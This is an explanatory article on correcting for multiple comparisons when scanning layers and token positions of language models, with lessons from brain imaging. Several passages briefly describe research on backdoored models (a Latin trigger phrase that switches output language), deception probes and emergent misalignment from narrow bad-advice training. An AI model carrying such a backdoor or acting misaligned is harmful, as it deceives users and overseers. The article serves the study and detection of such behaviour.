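# Correcting for multiple comparisons when scanning the layers and token positions of a language model

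## What a layer and position scan is, and why it produces false findings

When researchers run many statistical tests at once, some come out positive by chance. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. The usual remedy, multiple comparisons correction, is to require stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. The problem arises in interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, because researchers often run one test at every layer and token position of a language model and then report the places where it came out positive. This kind of search is called a scan, and each combination of layer and position is a cell. A scan may look for where a model recalls a fact, or for an internal sign that it is deceiving its user. Brain imaging has had the same problem since the 1990s, with far more tests per image, and much of what people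 know about correcting for it comes from that field.

### The grid of layers and tokens

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, that is, stacks of similar layers; Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, has 34 of them. The model holds one vector for each token (a list of 2,560 numbers in Gemma's case), and every layer reads these vectors and adds something to them. The running total is the residual stream. With $h_l$ for the vector that enters layer $l$, the equations that Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give for the update boil down to

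$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

The term $a_l$ comes from the layer's attention, which gathers information from other tokens, and $m_l$ comes from its MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Attention in these models carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones.

Recording every token's vector after every layer produces a grid with one column per token and one row per layer. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) presents an interactive viewer for this grid that lets a user read any cell, change it, and watch the layers above recompute.

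### Probes and patches

A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, trained to predict a label from the vector in a cell. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output) reveal that its answer is wrong. They had Mistral-7b-instruct answer questions, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained probes at every layer and every token from the end of the question to the end of the answer. They plotted the results as a heat map of layers against tokens, coloured by each probe's AUC, which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC was highest at the tokens that spell out the answer itself ("Hartford", in a sentence about the capital of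 Connecticut), mostly in the middle to later layers. On trivia questions the probe reached 0.85 there, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the response.

Other probe scans cover layers only, or a handful of cells. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports a probe at every layer for 12 combinations of model and dataset. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) compares deception detectors at layers 20, 40 and 44 and over different choices of token. One detector, applied to the first token of the response, scores 0.753 at layer 20 and 0.876 at layer 44. Differences of that size give people a reason to search the grid instead of choosing one cell in advance.

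A probe can detect information that the model never uses. In questions that need an intermediate step, such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, Zahedi and colleagues could read the state at two tokens, but changing it affected the answer at only one of them. Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information at a cell. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies the activation at that cell from one run into the other, lets the remaining layers recompute, and measures how much the output changes. In a list of country and capital questions ending with Russia, Zahedi and colleagues replaced the activation at the Russia cell with its counterpart from a prompt about Japan. Up to layer 21, this made Gemma answer "Tokyo". From layer 22 on, the answer stayed "Moscow" because later tokens had already received the country information.

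Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, scanned a family of models whose developers had planted a backdoor, a three-word Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French or German. They measured

$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid \tilde{x},\, a(\tilde{x}) \leftarrow a(x)) - \log p(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

where $x$ contains the real phrase, $\tilde{x}$ a fake one with the same number of tokens, $a$ is the activation they copied, and $y$ is the first token of the French or German continuation. A large $\Delta$ means that the copied activation carries something that separates the real phrase from the fake. The resulting heat map, layers against the tokens of the phrase, put the formation of the trigger between 7.5 and 25 per cent of the way up the model.

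Patching scans in 2022 led to the claim that factual associations often sit in MLP blocks of the middle layers, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) uses the same kind of scan, one layer and one token at a time, to find where a model compares numbers.

### 640 tests of nothing

In a hypothetical scan, the model has 32 layers and the prompts are 20 tokens long, which makes 640 cells. The researcher has 200 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair labeled "lie" and the other "truth", and tests at every cell whether the two kinds differ. Somebody assigned the labels within each pair by tossing a coin, so there is nothing to find.

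Each test returns a p-value, which *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* (Szucs and Ioannidis, 2017) defines as the probability of data at least as extreme as the observed data if the null hypothesis is true. Here, the null hypothesis is that the labels make no difference. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. When the null hypothesis holds, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each cell has a one in twenty chance of falling below 0.05. If it holds in all 640 cells, an average of 640 × 0.05 = 32 cells will pass.

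The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive anywhere in the set of tests. For $k$ independent tests at a threshold $\alpha$ it equals

$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^k$$

When there is no real effect, five tests at a threshold of 0.05 give a 23% chance of at least one false positive, and fourteen tests raise it above half. With 640 tests, the chance of no false positives is less than one in a hundred trillion. Lowering the threshold to 0.001 reduces the expected number of false positives to 0.64, but 47% of scans still contain at least one. In half of all 640-cell scans with no real effect, the smallest p-value is below about 0.0011, which would look like strong evidence to anyone who saw only that cell.

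The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. Suppose 40 of the 640 cells have a real effect strong enough that they always pass the test at 0.05. About 30 of the other 600 will pass by chance, so about 30 of the 70 cells on the map, or 43%, are false positives. If no cell has a real effect, the share is 100% whenever any cell passes.

This problem casts little doubt on results like that of Orgad and colleagues, who report an AUC of 0.85 with an uncertainty of 0.004. Chance does not produce an AUC that far above 0.5 when the uncertainty is so small. False findings are a greater risk when the effect is weak, the set of prompts is small, or the claim rests on one or two coloured squares in a heatmap.

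### The salmon in the scanner

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for nerve cell activity, and divides the brain into cubes about three millimetres across, called voxels. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* (Stelzer, Lohmann and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual experiment. Researchers scan a person under two conditions, such as listening to grammatical and then ungrammatical sentences. Software corrects for head movement, fits each brain to a common template, blurs the images, and tests every voxel for a difference between the conditions, which takes roughly 50,000 tests for a whole brain. Researchers then colour in the voxels that pass, producing the familiar blobs in images of brain activity.

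Early fMRI studies usually applied a threshold of p < 0.001 at each voxel, with no further correction. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* estimates that a typical experiment involves more than 100,000 tests, which would likely produce up to 100 false positive voxels at that threshold.

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, tried the standard analysis on a subject that could not have any brain activity. The subject was a salmon, about 18 inches long, which had come dead from a fish market an hour before the scan, according to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*. The team showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations, each for ten seconds with twelve seconds of rest after it, and asked it to determine what emotion the person was feeling.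 They then compared the photograph periods with the rest periods at each of 8,064 voxels. (The 130,000 voxels in Scientific American's *Lessons from a Dead Fish* are the count for a typical fMRI volume.)

At an uncorrected threshold of p < 0.001, and requiring at least three voxels to be active together, 16 voxels passed. Several of them formed a cluster inside the brain cavity. Bennett and colleagues then repeated the analysis twice, controlling first the family-wise error rate and then the false discovery rate. No voxel passed either time, even when they relaxed the rate to 0.25. Chance alone would produce about eight passing voxels out of 8,064 on average, so 16 is on the high side. But the images were blurred, and the analysis didn't account for the similarity between successive images. Both can move a count well away from its average.

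The salmon scan showed that a common analysis could produce a believable blob of activity where none was possible, though one scan is not enough to estimate how many published brain findings are false. The later journal paper, *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, reports that 67 of 260 fMRI articles published in NeuroImage in 2008 used no correction, as did 10 of 25 in Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience and 33 of 42 presenters at one conference poster session. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites an earlier count that found no formal correction in 41% of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012.

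*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on a version of BERT, an older language model, with random weights. In the uncorrected map, some cells still appear to respond to the sentiment of film reviews.

### Why false cells come in patches

The formula for the family-wise error rate treated the 640 cells as independent, but they are not, and neither are voxels. Blood flow links neighbouring voxels, and the blurring step links them further. Stelzer and colleagues calculate that with a blur two voxels wide, more than 90% of the signal in a voxel comes from its surroundings. The cells in a language model are linked without any blurring, because the architecture connects them.

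The strongest dependence is between cells at the same token position in adjacent layers. Each layer adds to the vector it receives and passes on the sum, so these cells hold similar numbers. Researchers usually measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) finds similarities above 95% between adjacent layers in part of the upper stack, for example from layer 23 to 28 of one model. In Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, *OrthoRank* (2025) reports high similarity between neighbouring layers and a steady fall as the gap between layers widens. The similarity also depends on the size of each layer's addition. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B the layers' contributions, relative to the residual stream, drop sharply around the middle of the model and recover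 only in the last few layers. Cosine similarity is only an indirect guide to whether the tests at two layers agree, which is what matters here, because a large component shared by all prompts raises the similarity without making the tests agree.

Attention links the columns. When Zahedi and colleagues edit a cell, the change spreads to cells above it and to the right, because the computations at later tokens use the altered vector. The blur in a brain image fades with distance, but attention can carry information from the third token to the twentieth and leave the tokens between them almost unchanged, so two cells may be correlated without being neighbours.

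Every cell also uses the same prompts. Suppose one prompt in each pair happens to be a little more formal than the other. If a coin flip assigns the labels in each of 200 pairs, then about one time in 25 the more formal prompt will get the same label in at least 115 of them. A probe for "lie" can then do slightly better than guessing by picking up formality at every cell where formality is readable, which may be half the map. A single chance imbalance in the labels can therefore produce hundreds of false findings.

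However the cells are correlated, the expected number of false cells stays the same, because each cell still has a one in twenty chance of passing and the expected total is the sum of those chances. Correlation does change how much the number varies around that average. *Variance of the number of false discoveries* (Owen, 2005) made this point for genetics, where one study may test thousands of genes. The expected number of false discoveries is easy to obtain, but dependence between the tests greatly affects the variance. Three versions of the 640-cell scan, all with nothing to find and a threshold of 0.05, illustrate how large this effect can be.

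| How the cells go together | Average number of false cells | Standard deviation | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 32 | 5.5 | almost 100% |
| 40 blocks of 16 cells, identical within a block | 32 | 22 | 87% |
| All 640 identical | 32 | 139 | 5% |

In the last row, 19 out of 20 scans are blank and the other is fully coloured. Real models fall somewhere between the extremes. In the middle row, the variance is 16 times that of independent cells, and a typical map has two solid patches of 16 cells on an empty background. *Statistical tests for the intersection of independent lists of genes* (2012) similarly derives an unchanged mean and a variance multiplied by a constant from a simple model of correlated genes.

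Such a map is more misleading than 32 scattered specks, because people expect noise to look speckled and can mistake the map for a discovery. They are partly right, since according to *Geometry‐derived statistical significance*, true findings in brain images tend to form clusters, while false ones tend to be scattered in clusters of only a few voxels. But cluster size becomes a less reliable guide as the correlation grows. Bennett and colleagues cite a simulation of pure noise in which at least one cluster almost always passed a threshold of p < 0.005 and a minimum size of 10 voxels.

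Real and chance effects are even harder to tell apart in model scans. Information that a layer writes into the residual stream tends to stay there, so a real effect often appears as a vertical stripe that starts at some layer and continues through later layers at one token. A chance association at that layer can persist in the same way and produce the same stripe. A patch of cells can still count as evidence if it is larger than the correlation between cells would produce by chance, and cluster methods are used to estimate that size.

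## Deciding which tests count together and what counts as one observation

Every correction for multiple comparisons depends on how many tests the researcher counts and how many independent observations each test uses. Neither number is obvious. The 640-cell scan might count as 640 tests, as 404, or as part of a set of 7,680, and its 200 pairs of prompts may carry no more information than 30 independent pairs. Researchers need to settle both numbers before they compute anything, because afterwards it is tempting to pick the ones that make the map look best.

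### What belongs in the family

A family is the set of tests over which statisticians control an error rate. The obvious members are the tests in one map of layers and positions, but few researchers make only one map. Measuring each effect in two ways, with three sets of prompts, on two models produces 12 maps and 7,680 tests, and testing individual attention heads or learned features would multiply the count again. If the researcher corrects each map separately at 5%, the maps are independent and there are no real effects, the chance of a false positive in at least one map is 46%.

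Brain imaging has the same problem. Alberton, Nichols and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple testing correction over contrasts for brain imaging*, argue that researchers must correct across contrasts (comparisons between groups or conditions) as well as across voxels. They sorted 278 children into five groups by the amount of water outside their cells, and compared the sizes of brain structures in the lowest group with those in each of the others. They found 54 differences without correcting across the four comparisons, and 40 after correcting. *Mega‐analysis methods in ENIGMA*, from a brain imaging consortium, extends the advice to studies that take several measurements, such as cortical thickness and area.

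But Alberton and colleagues would count only the hypotheses that a researcher cares about, and this choice changed their results. They sorted the same children by social status and compared the lowest group with the other four. Two differences survived correction, in the left hippocampus and the right amygdala, but none survived when they corrected for all 20 possible comparisons between groups.

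The most defensible rule is to group tests by the claim they support, so a family should contain every test that the researcher would have accepted as evidence for that claim. For "this model represents deception somewhere", the family includes every cell, both measures, and each prompt set that could have served as the demonstration. A separate claim about factual recall gets its own family, even in the same paper. When tests are correlated, a large family reduces statistical power less than its size suggests, provided the correction takes the correlation into account. Permutation methods do this by shuffling the data in the same way for every test, as *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging* explains.

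Rubin, in *multiple testing*, argues against large families of tests. He gives the example of a survey that compares the drinking of men and women, of young and older people, and of the English and Italians. Rubin sees no reason to correct across the three comparisons unless somebody wants to claim that at least one of them shows a difference, which few people do.

This is a good argument against pooling unrelated scans, but the tests within a scan still need correcting. Someone who tests 640 cells and reports the positive ones is asking whether at least one cell shows an effect, because a positive result in any cell would have counted. But if a researcher's theory predicts an effect at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, and they test the other 639 cells out of curiosity, the predicted test is a family of one, provided they wrote the prediction down before running the scan.

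A claim can also require every test to pass. If a researcher claims that two models both show an effect, and each model's scan has a 5% family-wise error rate, the chance of making that claim falsely is at most 5%, so the researcher doesn't need to correct further for the number of models.

The harm from splitting a family of tests depends on which error rate is being controlled. Bonferroni's method divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so correcting two halves of a family separately doubles the error rate permitted across the whole family, as Efron (2008) points out in *Simultaneous inference*. The false discovery rate is a proportion, so it mostly stays controlled after a split, as long as each part yields a reasonable number of findings.

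Pooling tests into one analysis can also distort the findings. Efron reanalysed brain scans of six dyslexic and six other children, with 15,443 voxels each. A single analysis at a false discovery rate of 10% picked out 198 voxels, nine of them in the back half of the brain. Separate analyses picked out 281 in the front half and none in the back. Efron also looked at a band of 1,956 voxels near the peak of the effect, where all the values were higher than elsewhere, possibly because of a bias in the scanner. No voxel stood out when measured against the band's own baseline. Early and late layers of a language model could differ in the same way, which would be a reason to analyse them separately. But each new way of dividing the voxels changed the findings, so a researcher should choose the divisions in advance.

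### Two published choices

Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, grouped their tests by claim. They gave models questions without saying whether to reason, and scored whether the models behaved more as they do when told to reason step by step or when told to answer directly. Their main claims rest on 16 average scores, one for each combination of two models, two software systems for running them, and four sets of 50 questions. The one measurement that intervened inside the network always used layer 18, so the choice of layer did not add to the number of tests.

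Seven of the 16 scores were significant at 0.05 without correction, and six remained so after Holm's procedure, a stepwise refinement of Bonferroni's method. The seventh was for a negative control, single-step arithmetic, which should involve no hidden reasoning. Its p-value rose from 0.046 to 0.461. Singh and colleagues put 24 robustness checks in a second family, and all 24 survived correction. They also recomputed the score from each of the 63 possible combinations of its six ingredients and corrected within each set of 63. On the main mathematics questions, the correction lowered the share of significant combinations from 84–91% to 65–84%.

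Eight of the 16 tests were negative controls, where the researchers hoped to find no effect, so a stricter threshold helped them. Correcting the controls as a separate family of eight would not have changed which results were significant. The arithmetic result would still have had a corrected p-value of about 0.37, and the six positive results would have passed more easily in a smaller family. For a control, though, the uncorrected p-value of 0.046 is the more cautious figure, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a non-significant control doesn't show that the effect is zero.

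In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) chose much smaller families. They used the activations of a multilingual BERT model to predict the brain activity of people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. For each pair of the model's 12 layers, they tested whether one layer predicted activity better than the other in each of 416 brain regions. They controlled the false discovery rate at 5% across the 416 regions, separately for each pair. The 66 pairs gave 66 families and 27,456 tests per language. If the layers did not differ, we could expect about three of the 66 families to contain at least one false positive.

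Yang and colleagues mainly conclude that most pairs of layers hardly differ. Lenient correction does not undermine this conclusion, because extra false positives would make the layers look more different. In the Mandarin data, however, they report a small set of regions where layers 5–6 differ from layers 10–12. This is a positive finding from a search through 66 maps, so all 66 belong in its family of tests. Several neighbouring pairs of layers show the same pattern, which is only mildly reassuring because neighbouring layers have similar activations.

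Researchers should report the size of whatever family they choose. *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study* lists the number of voxels tested and the method of correction among the details to report. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects across every comparison the user runs, including those the user might prefer not to report. For a scan, this means listing all the layers, positions, measures and prompt sets the researcher tried.

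### Cells that cannot show an effect

Some cells, called structural zeros, cannot show an effect, whatever the model has learned. For example, the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Chile is" both begin with "The capital of". Attention never carries information from later tokens to earlier ones (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025, *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*), so both runs compute the same activations for those three words at every layer, and patching there replaces an activation with a copy of itself. Cells after the last layer are also structural zeros for every token except the last. The next-token prediction depends only on the last token's vector, and no attention remains to carry information between tokens, so changing any other token's vector at that point does nothing.

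Suppose the paired prompts in the 640-cell scan first differ at the eighth token. The seven columns before it contain 224 structural zeros, and the top row adds 12 more, leaving 404 cells to search.

The list depends on the test. A probe may well read a label from an earlier token after the last layer, even though patching it there would have no effect. If the researcher instead patches the vectors that enter the last layer, that layer's attention can still pass the change to the last token.

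Excluding structural zeros relaxes a Bonferroni threshold only a little, from 0.00008 to 0.00012. A better reason to exclude them is that rounding errors can leave tiny differences between two runs that should be identical. A t-test divides the average difference by its estimated uncertainty, so even a difference of a billionth can be significant if it is consistent. These cells are still worth computing once, because a sizeable effect in any of them means the code has a bug.

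A researcher can also leave out cells that are irrelevant to the question. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports patching the residual stream at a single position, the last token before the model states its choice. Patching all positions at once would just reproduce the run that supplied the activations. Using one position means the correction only has to cover the layers at that position.

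All of this is legitimate if the reasons would have been the same whatever the map showed, but it is not legitimate to exclude cells after seeing the map. If a researcher finds the smallest of 640 p-values in layer 14, then decides that only layer 14 was of interest and corrects for its 20 cells, the threshold becomes 0.05/20 = 0.0025. If there are no real effects and the cells are independent, the chance that at least one of the 640 p-values falls below that threshold is 80%, not 5%.

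### Lining up prompts of different length

A column of the map makes sense only if it stands for the same thing in every prompt. The twelfth token may be a name in one prompt and a comma in the next, and averaging their results can hide a real effect.

The simplest solution is to generate all prompts from one template and keep only those with the same number of tokens. *What's in a Name?* (2026), which examines whether models recognise drugs by fragments of their names, reports patching on 168 sets of prompts in which the real and invented drug names had equal token counts. The model's answers to the real and invented names also had to differ measurably. Selecting prompts this way limits the claim to names that meet both conditions.

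Haklay and colleagues describe choosing a few tokens by their role, an alternative that keeps more of the data. In sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", researchers have used five roles: the indirect object (Mary), the first mention of the subject (John), the token after it, the second mention, and the end of the prompt. With 32 layers, that makes 160 tests instead of 640.

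Their own method divides each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They add up the scores within each span, then average over prompts. Effects of opposite sign can cancel in the sum. When they ranked the connections inside GPT-2 small with and without such cancellation across positions, 17.1% of the top 1% changed, compared with 3.9% between rankings from different subsets of the data. Short spans limit the cancellation, but it is still worth checking important spans token by token.

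Prompts with fixed headings allow a fourth approach. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* matches the headings across prompts and interpolates between them. If a section has 10 tokens in one prompt and 14 in the other, this method pairs the tokens halfway through each. The two tokens may be different words, so a cell in the resulting map represents only a relative position, such as "about halfway through the section on constraints".

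### When 200 prompts count as 30

The number of rows in a dataset is often a poor guide to how much evidence it contains. Suppose the 200 pairs come from 10 templates, 20 from each, and that results from the same template have a correlation of 0.3. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values of language models, gives the standard formula for this situation, the design effect of the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

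$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1)$$

The design effect is $1 + (\bar{n} - 1)\rho$, where $\bar{n}$ is the average number of observations per group and $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. With $\bar{n} = 20$ and $\rho = 0.3$, it is 6.7, so the 200 pairs carry about as much information as 200/6.7 ≈ 30 independent ones. The standard error is 2.6 times what a calculation that treats the pairs as independent would give. Correcting for this reduces a cell's z-score from 4 (p = 0.00006) to about 1.5 (p = 0.12).

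More prompts from the same templates barely help:

| Prompt pairs | Templates | Design effect | Equivalent independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 6.7 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 30.7 | 33 |
| 200 | 50 | 1.9 | 105 |
| 200 | 100 | 1.3 | 154 |

The choice of unit depends on how researchers sampled the data and assigned the conditions, as well as on correlation, as *GYROval* notes. In the coin-toss example every pair had its own toss, so the pair is the right unit for asking whether the labels made a difference in those 200 pairs. In a real study of lying, the template usually determines how the dishonest prompt differs from the honest one, so the 20 pairs made from one template share that difference, which might be the word "pretend". To claim that a finding holds for other wordings, the researcher has to use the template as the unit. For the same reason, a probe should be tested on templates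 that weren't in its training data.

The usual remedy is a clustered standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes it as a sliding scale, from counting a group as one observation when its scores are perfectly correlated to counting each score in full when they are uncorrelated. The method needs many groups. *GYROval* gives a rough minimum of 50 and a false positive rate of 8–12% for a test at the 5% level with 11 to 20 groups. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models with little data, also warns against confidence intervals based on these standard errors in small samples.

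With ten templates, averaging within each template and testing the ten averages is safer. One such test flips the signs of the averages at random to see how large an overall difference can arise by chance. Ten signs have only 1,024 possible patterns, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. No cell could then pass a Bonferroni threshold for 404 cells, however strong its effect. A single threshold for the largest value on the whole map avoids this limit, but writing more templates is better.

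Repeated answers to the same prompt create the same problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), which studied how training on narrow bad advice makes a model misbehave more widely, used the prompt rather than the individual answer as the unit of analysis. In one condition, 27.7% of 2,100 answers were misaligned, with a 95% interval from 21.3% to 34.6%. Treating the answers as independent would have given an interval from roughly 25.8% to 29.6%. The squared ratio of the widths implies a design effect of about 12.

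Large effects usually remain significant when the analysis allows for correlation between observations. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) includes a reanalysis of data on up to 2,700 invented biographies, with answers to up to 116 survey questions for each. The reanalysis allowed for correlation between answers that share a biography or a question. The large effects of ideology remained significant, but several small effects of race and age did not. Most of the doubtful cells on a scan's map resemble these small effects.

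### One model is one subject

In brain imaging, one observation is normally one person. For English, Yang and colleagues used a public dataset of 49 people who listened to a 94-minute audiobook in a scanner that took an image every two seconds. This produced about 2,800 images per person and nearly 140,000 altogether, but their comparison of two layers used 49 numbers per region, one for each listener. That comparison supports conclusions about other healthy young English speakers, but it is much weaker evidence about other stories, because everyone heard the same one.

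A typical model scan uses hundreds of prompts but only one model, so it resembles a brain study of a single person. The scan supports a claim about that model on prompts of that kind. That is sometimes enough. For example, a company that wants a deception detector for its next release doesn't need to know whether the same cell works in a competitor's model.

Broader claims need different units of observation. A claim about a training method needs several training runs with different random seeds, and each run counts as one observation. A claim about language models in general needs several models, preferably from different developers, because models in the same family share much of their data and design. Running the same model again does not add an observation for either kind of claim. Singh and colleagues ran the same two models on the same questions in two software systems, and the scores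 on the main mathematics questions differed by at most 0.08. This is a useful check on the software, but it adds no new models. Nadaf states that all the results come from one model, one family and one scale.

Even one extra model can be informative. *What's in a Name?* reports similar patching patterns in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the patterns are not specific to one developer's model. Yang and colleagues repeated their English layer comparison on GPT-2 and Mistral. GPT-2's layers differed as little as BERT's, but Mistral's differed more, in a limited set of regions.

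Testing a handful of models still gives little evidence of how common an effect is. If the effect appears in all three models tested, and those three are a random sample, the 95% lower bound on the share of models that have it is only 37%.

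## Choosing the null: shuffled labels, random directions and untrained networks

To show that a result is larger than chance would produce, a researcher needs to know what results to expect by chance. A formula gives this for a difference between two averages, but no formula covers a probe tuned on some prompts and scored on others. Researchers therefore repeat the whole analysis many times in a situation without the effect, called the null, and compare the real result with those runs. There are several possible nulls for a language model, and a result can be far above one and indistinguishable from another.

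### The p-value from a set of null runs

Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the real result at a cell, such as a probe's accuracy, and let $T_1, \dots, T_B$ be the results of $B$ null runs. The Monte Carlo p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where # counts the null results at least as large as the real one. The added 1 stands for the real result itself. If the null hypothesis is true, the real result is one more draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ values. Its chance of coming first is $1/(B+1)$.

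Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found that many published methods and programs in genetics left out the 1, which gives a p-value of zero whenever the real result beats every null run. With 20 null runs and a threshold of 0.05, this raises the false positive rate from 5% to 2/21, or 9.5%. The mistake is much more harmful in a large search. If a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each and no gene has any effect, about 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero. No correction for multiple comparisons can remove them, because zero multiplied by 30,000 is still zero. In a 640-cell scan with 200 shuffles, about three cells would pass this way.

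The smallest p-value the formula can return is $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.048 for 20 null runs and 0.0099 for 100. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how word representations develop during training, used 20 shuffles per test, so a p-value below 0.05 meant that the real accuracy exceeded the accuracy on all 20 shuffles. A test with few null runs is still valid, but it may not be able to pass a strict threshold. Passing Bonferroni's threshold for 404 cells requires at least 8,079 null runs.

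More runs help only while there are new arrangements to try. With ten templates, there are 1,024 sign patterns, so 10,000 random draws will include the original about ten times and the p-value will stay near 0.001. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact when the random arrangements all differ from one another and from the original, and there are no ties. When arrangements can repeat, the formula overstates the p-value, by about 2% of its value according to Phipson and Smyth when the p-value is 0.05 and there are 1,000 possible arrangements.

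### When labels may be shuffled

Shuffling works only if the shuffled data would be as likely as the real data under the null hypothesis, a property called exchangeability. In *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014) define it for brain imaging as a joint distribution that stays the same when the observations are reordered. Exchangeability does not require a normal distribution. It does not strictly require independence either, because observations that are all equally correlated with one another are also exchangeable.

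In the coin-toss scan of 200 prompt pairs, each toss could have gone the other way, so the researcher may swap the two labels within any pair. Shuffling all 400 labels freely would be wrong because it would give some pairs two lies and others none, which the coin tosses could not produce. When the prompts in a pair resemble each other, free shuffling also makes the average difference between lies and truths vary more than swapping within pairs does, and this can hide a real effect.

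When the template is the unit of replication, the researcher must swap the labels of all 20 pairs from a template together. In the earlier example of 10 templates with a correlation of 0.3 within each, swapping each pair separately would make the null distribution 2.6 times too narrow, and a test at the 5% level would give a false positive about 45% of the time.

Winkler and colleagues call these groups exchangeability blocks. Some designs allow shuffling only within a block, while others require each block to move as a whole. They exclude the series of images from a single person's brain scan, because successive images resemble each other and can't be shuffled freely. Tokens in a text have the same problem. A researcher who labels every token in 50 documents as honest or deceptive has 50 blocks to shuffle, regardless of how many tokens the documents contain.

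Shuffling labels within blocks can also control for a known nuisance variable. *Learning to Read Out* shuffles word categories only among tokens of similar frequency, length and type, so a probe cannot beat the null by detecting that animal names are short. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for token position, which matters in any scan across positions. Its probes predict whether a hidden state copied from a model's written reasoning will help the model solve the task. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. Shuffling the labels only among states at the same position keeps that advantage in the null. All 50 probes at the layers in the main text still did better with the real labels, by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

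### Why skewed patching scores are a problem

Many patching scans have no labels to shuffle. Each pair of prompts gives one number, the change in output after the patch, and the question is whether the average change differs from zero. The usual solution is to flip the signs at random, as with the template averages. According to Winkler and colleagues, sign-flipping assumes that the observations are independent and that, without a real effect, their distribution is symmetric about zero, so that a change of +2 is as likely as a change of −2.

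Patching scores can easily break the second assumption, because a patch may change the output a little for most prompts and a lot for a few. Suppose a patch raises the log-probability of the answer by 0.1 in 90% of possible templates and lowers it by 0.9 in the other 10%. The average effect is zero. But in 35% of random samples of ten templates, all ten scores are positive, and the test returns its smallest possible p-value, 1/1,024. Rejecting symmetry about zero is correct here, but a researcher would report a positive average effect that does not exist.

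In simulations with skewed errors, Winkler and colleagues found that sign-flipping needed larger samples to bring the error rate close to 5%. With small samples, the two procedures they recommend mostly had error rates slightly below 5%, while several others had erratic error rates. Sign-flipping also produced too many false positives in some real brain data.

A control patch avoids the problem. For each pair of prompts, the researcher patches once with the activation of interest and once with an activation from a comparable prompt that lacks the feature, then subtracts the second effect from the first. If the feature has no effect, the two patches are interchangeable, so the result is symmetric about zero even if the individual effects are skewed. Measures that cannot be negative, such as the distance between two output distributions, always need this control because their average is above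 zero whenever the patch changes the output.

### What each null can rule out

Shuffling the labels breaks every connection between them and the activations. A probe that does better on the real labels than on shuffled ones has therefore found some connection, but it may be a trivial one, such as the presence of a particular word in the prompt. Random directions and untrained networks keep more of the original setup, so they rule out more of these trivial explanations.

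| Null | What stays the same | What a result above the null suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Model, prompts, activations | The activations are related to the label in some way |
| Control task | Model, words, type of probe | The probe does more than memorise a label for each word |
| Another model reading the same prompts | Prompts, labels | This model's activations hold more than the other model gets from the prompts |
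| Randomly reinitialised network | Architecture, tokens, prompts, labels | Training made the label easier to read |
| Reinitialised layers on trained embeddings | The same, plus the trained word vectors | The trained layers add something to the word vectors |
| Random directions at the same layer | Model, layer, kind of intervention | This direction affects the output more than an arbitrary one |

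*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests partly trained models and random rotations of the activations as nulls. A linear probe with the usual penalty on large weights reaches the same accuracy after any rotation, so the rotation null can test claims about individual neurons but not claims about what a linear probe can read.

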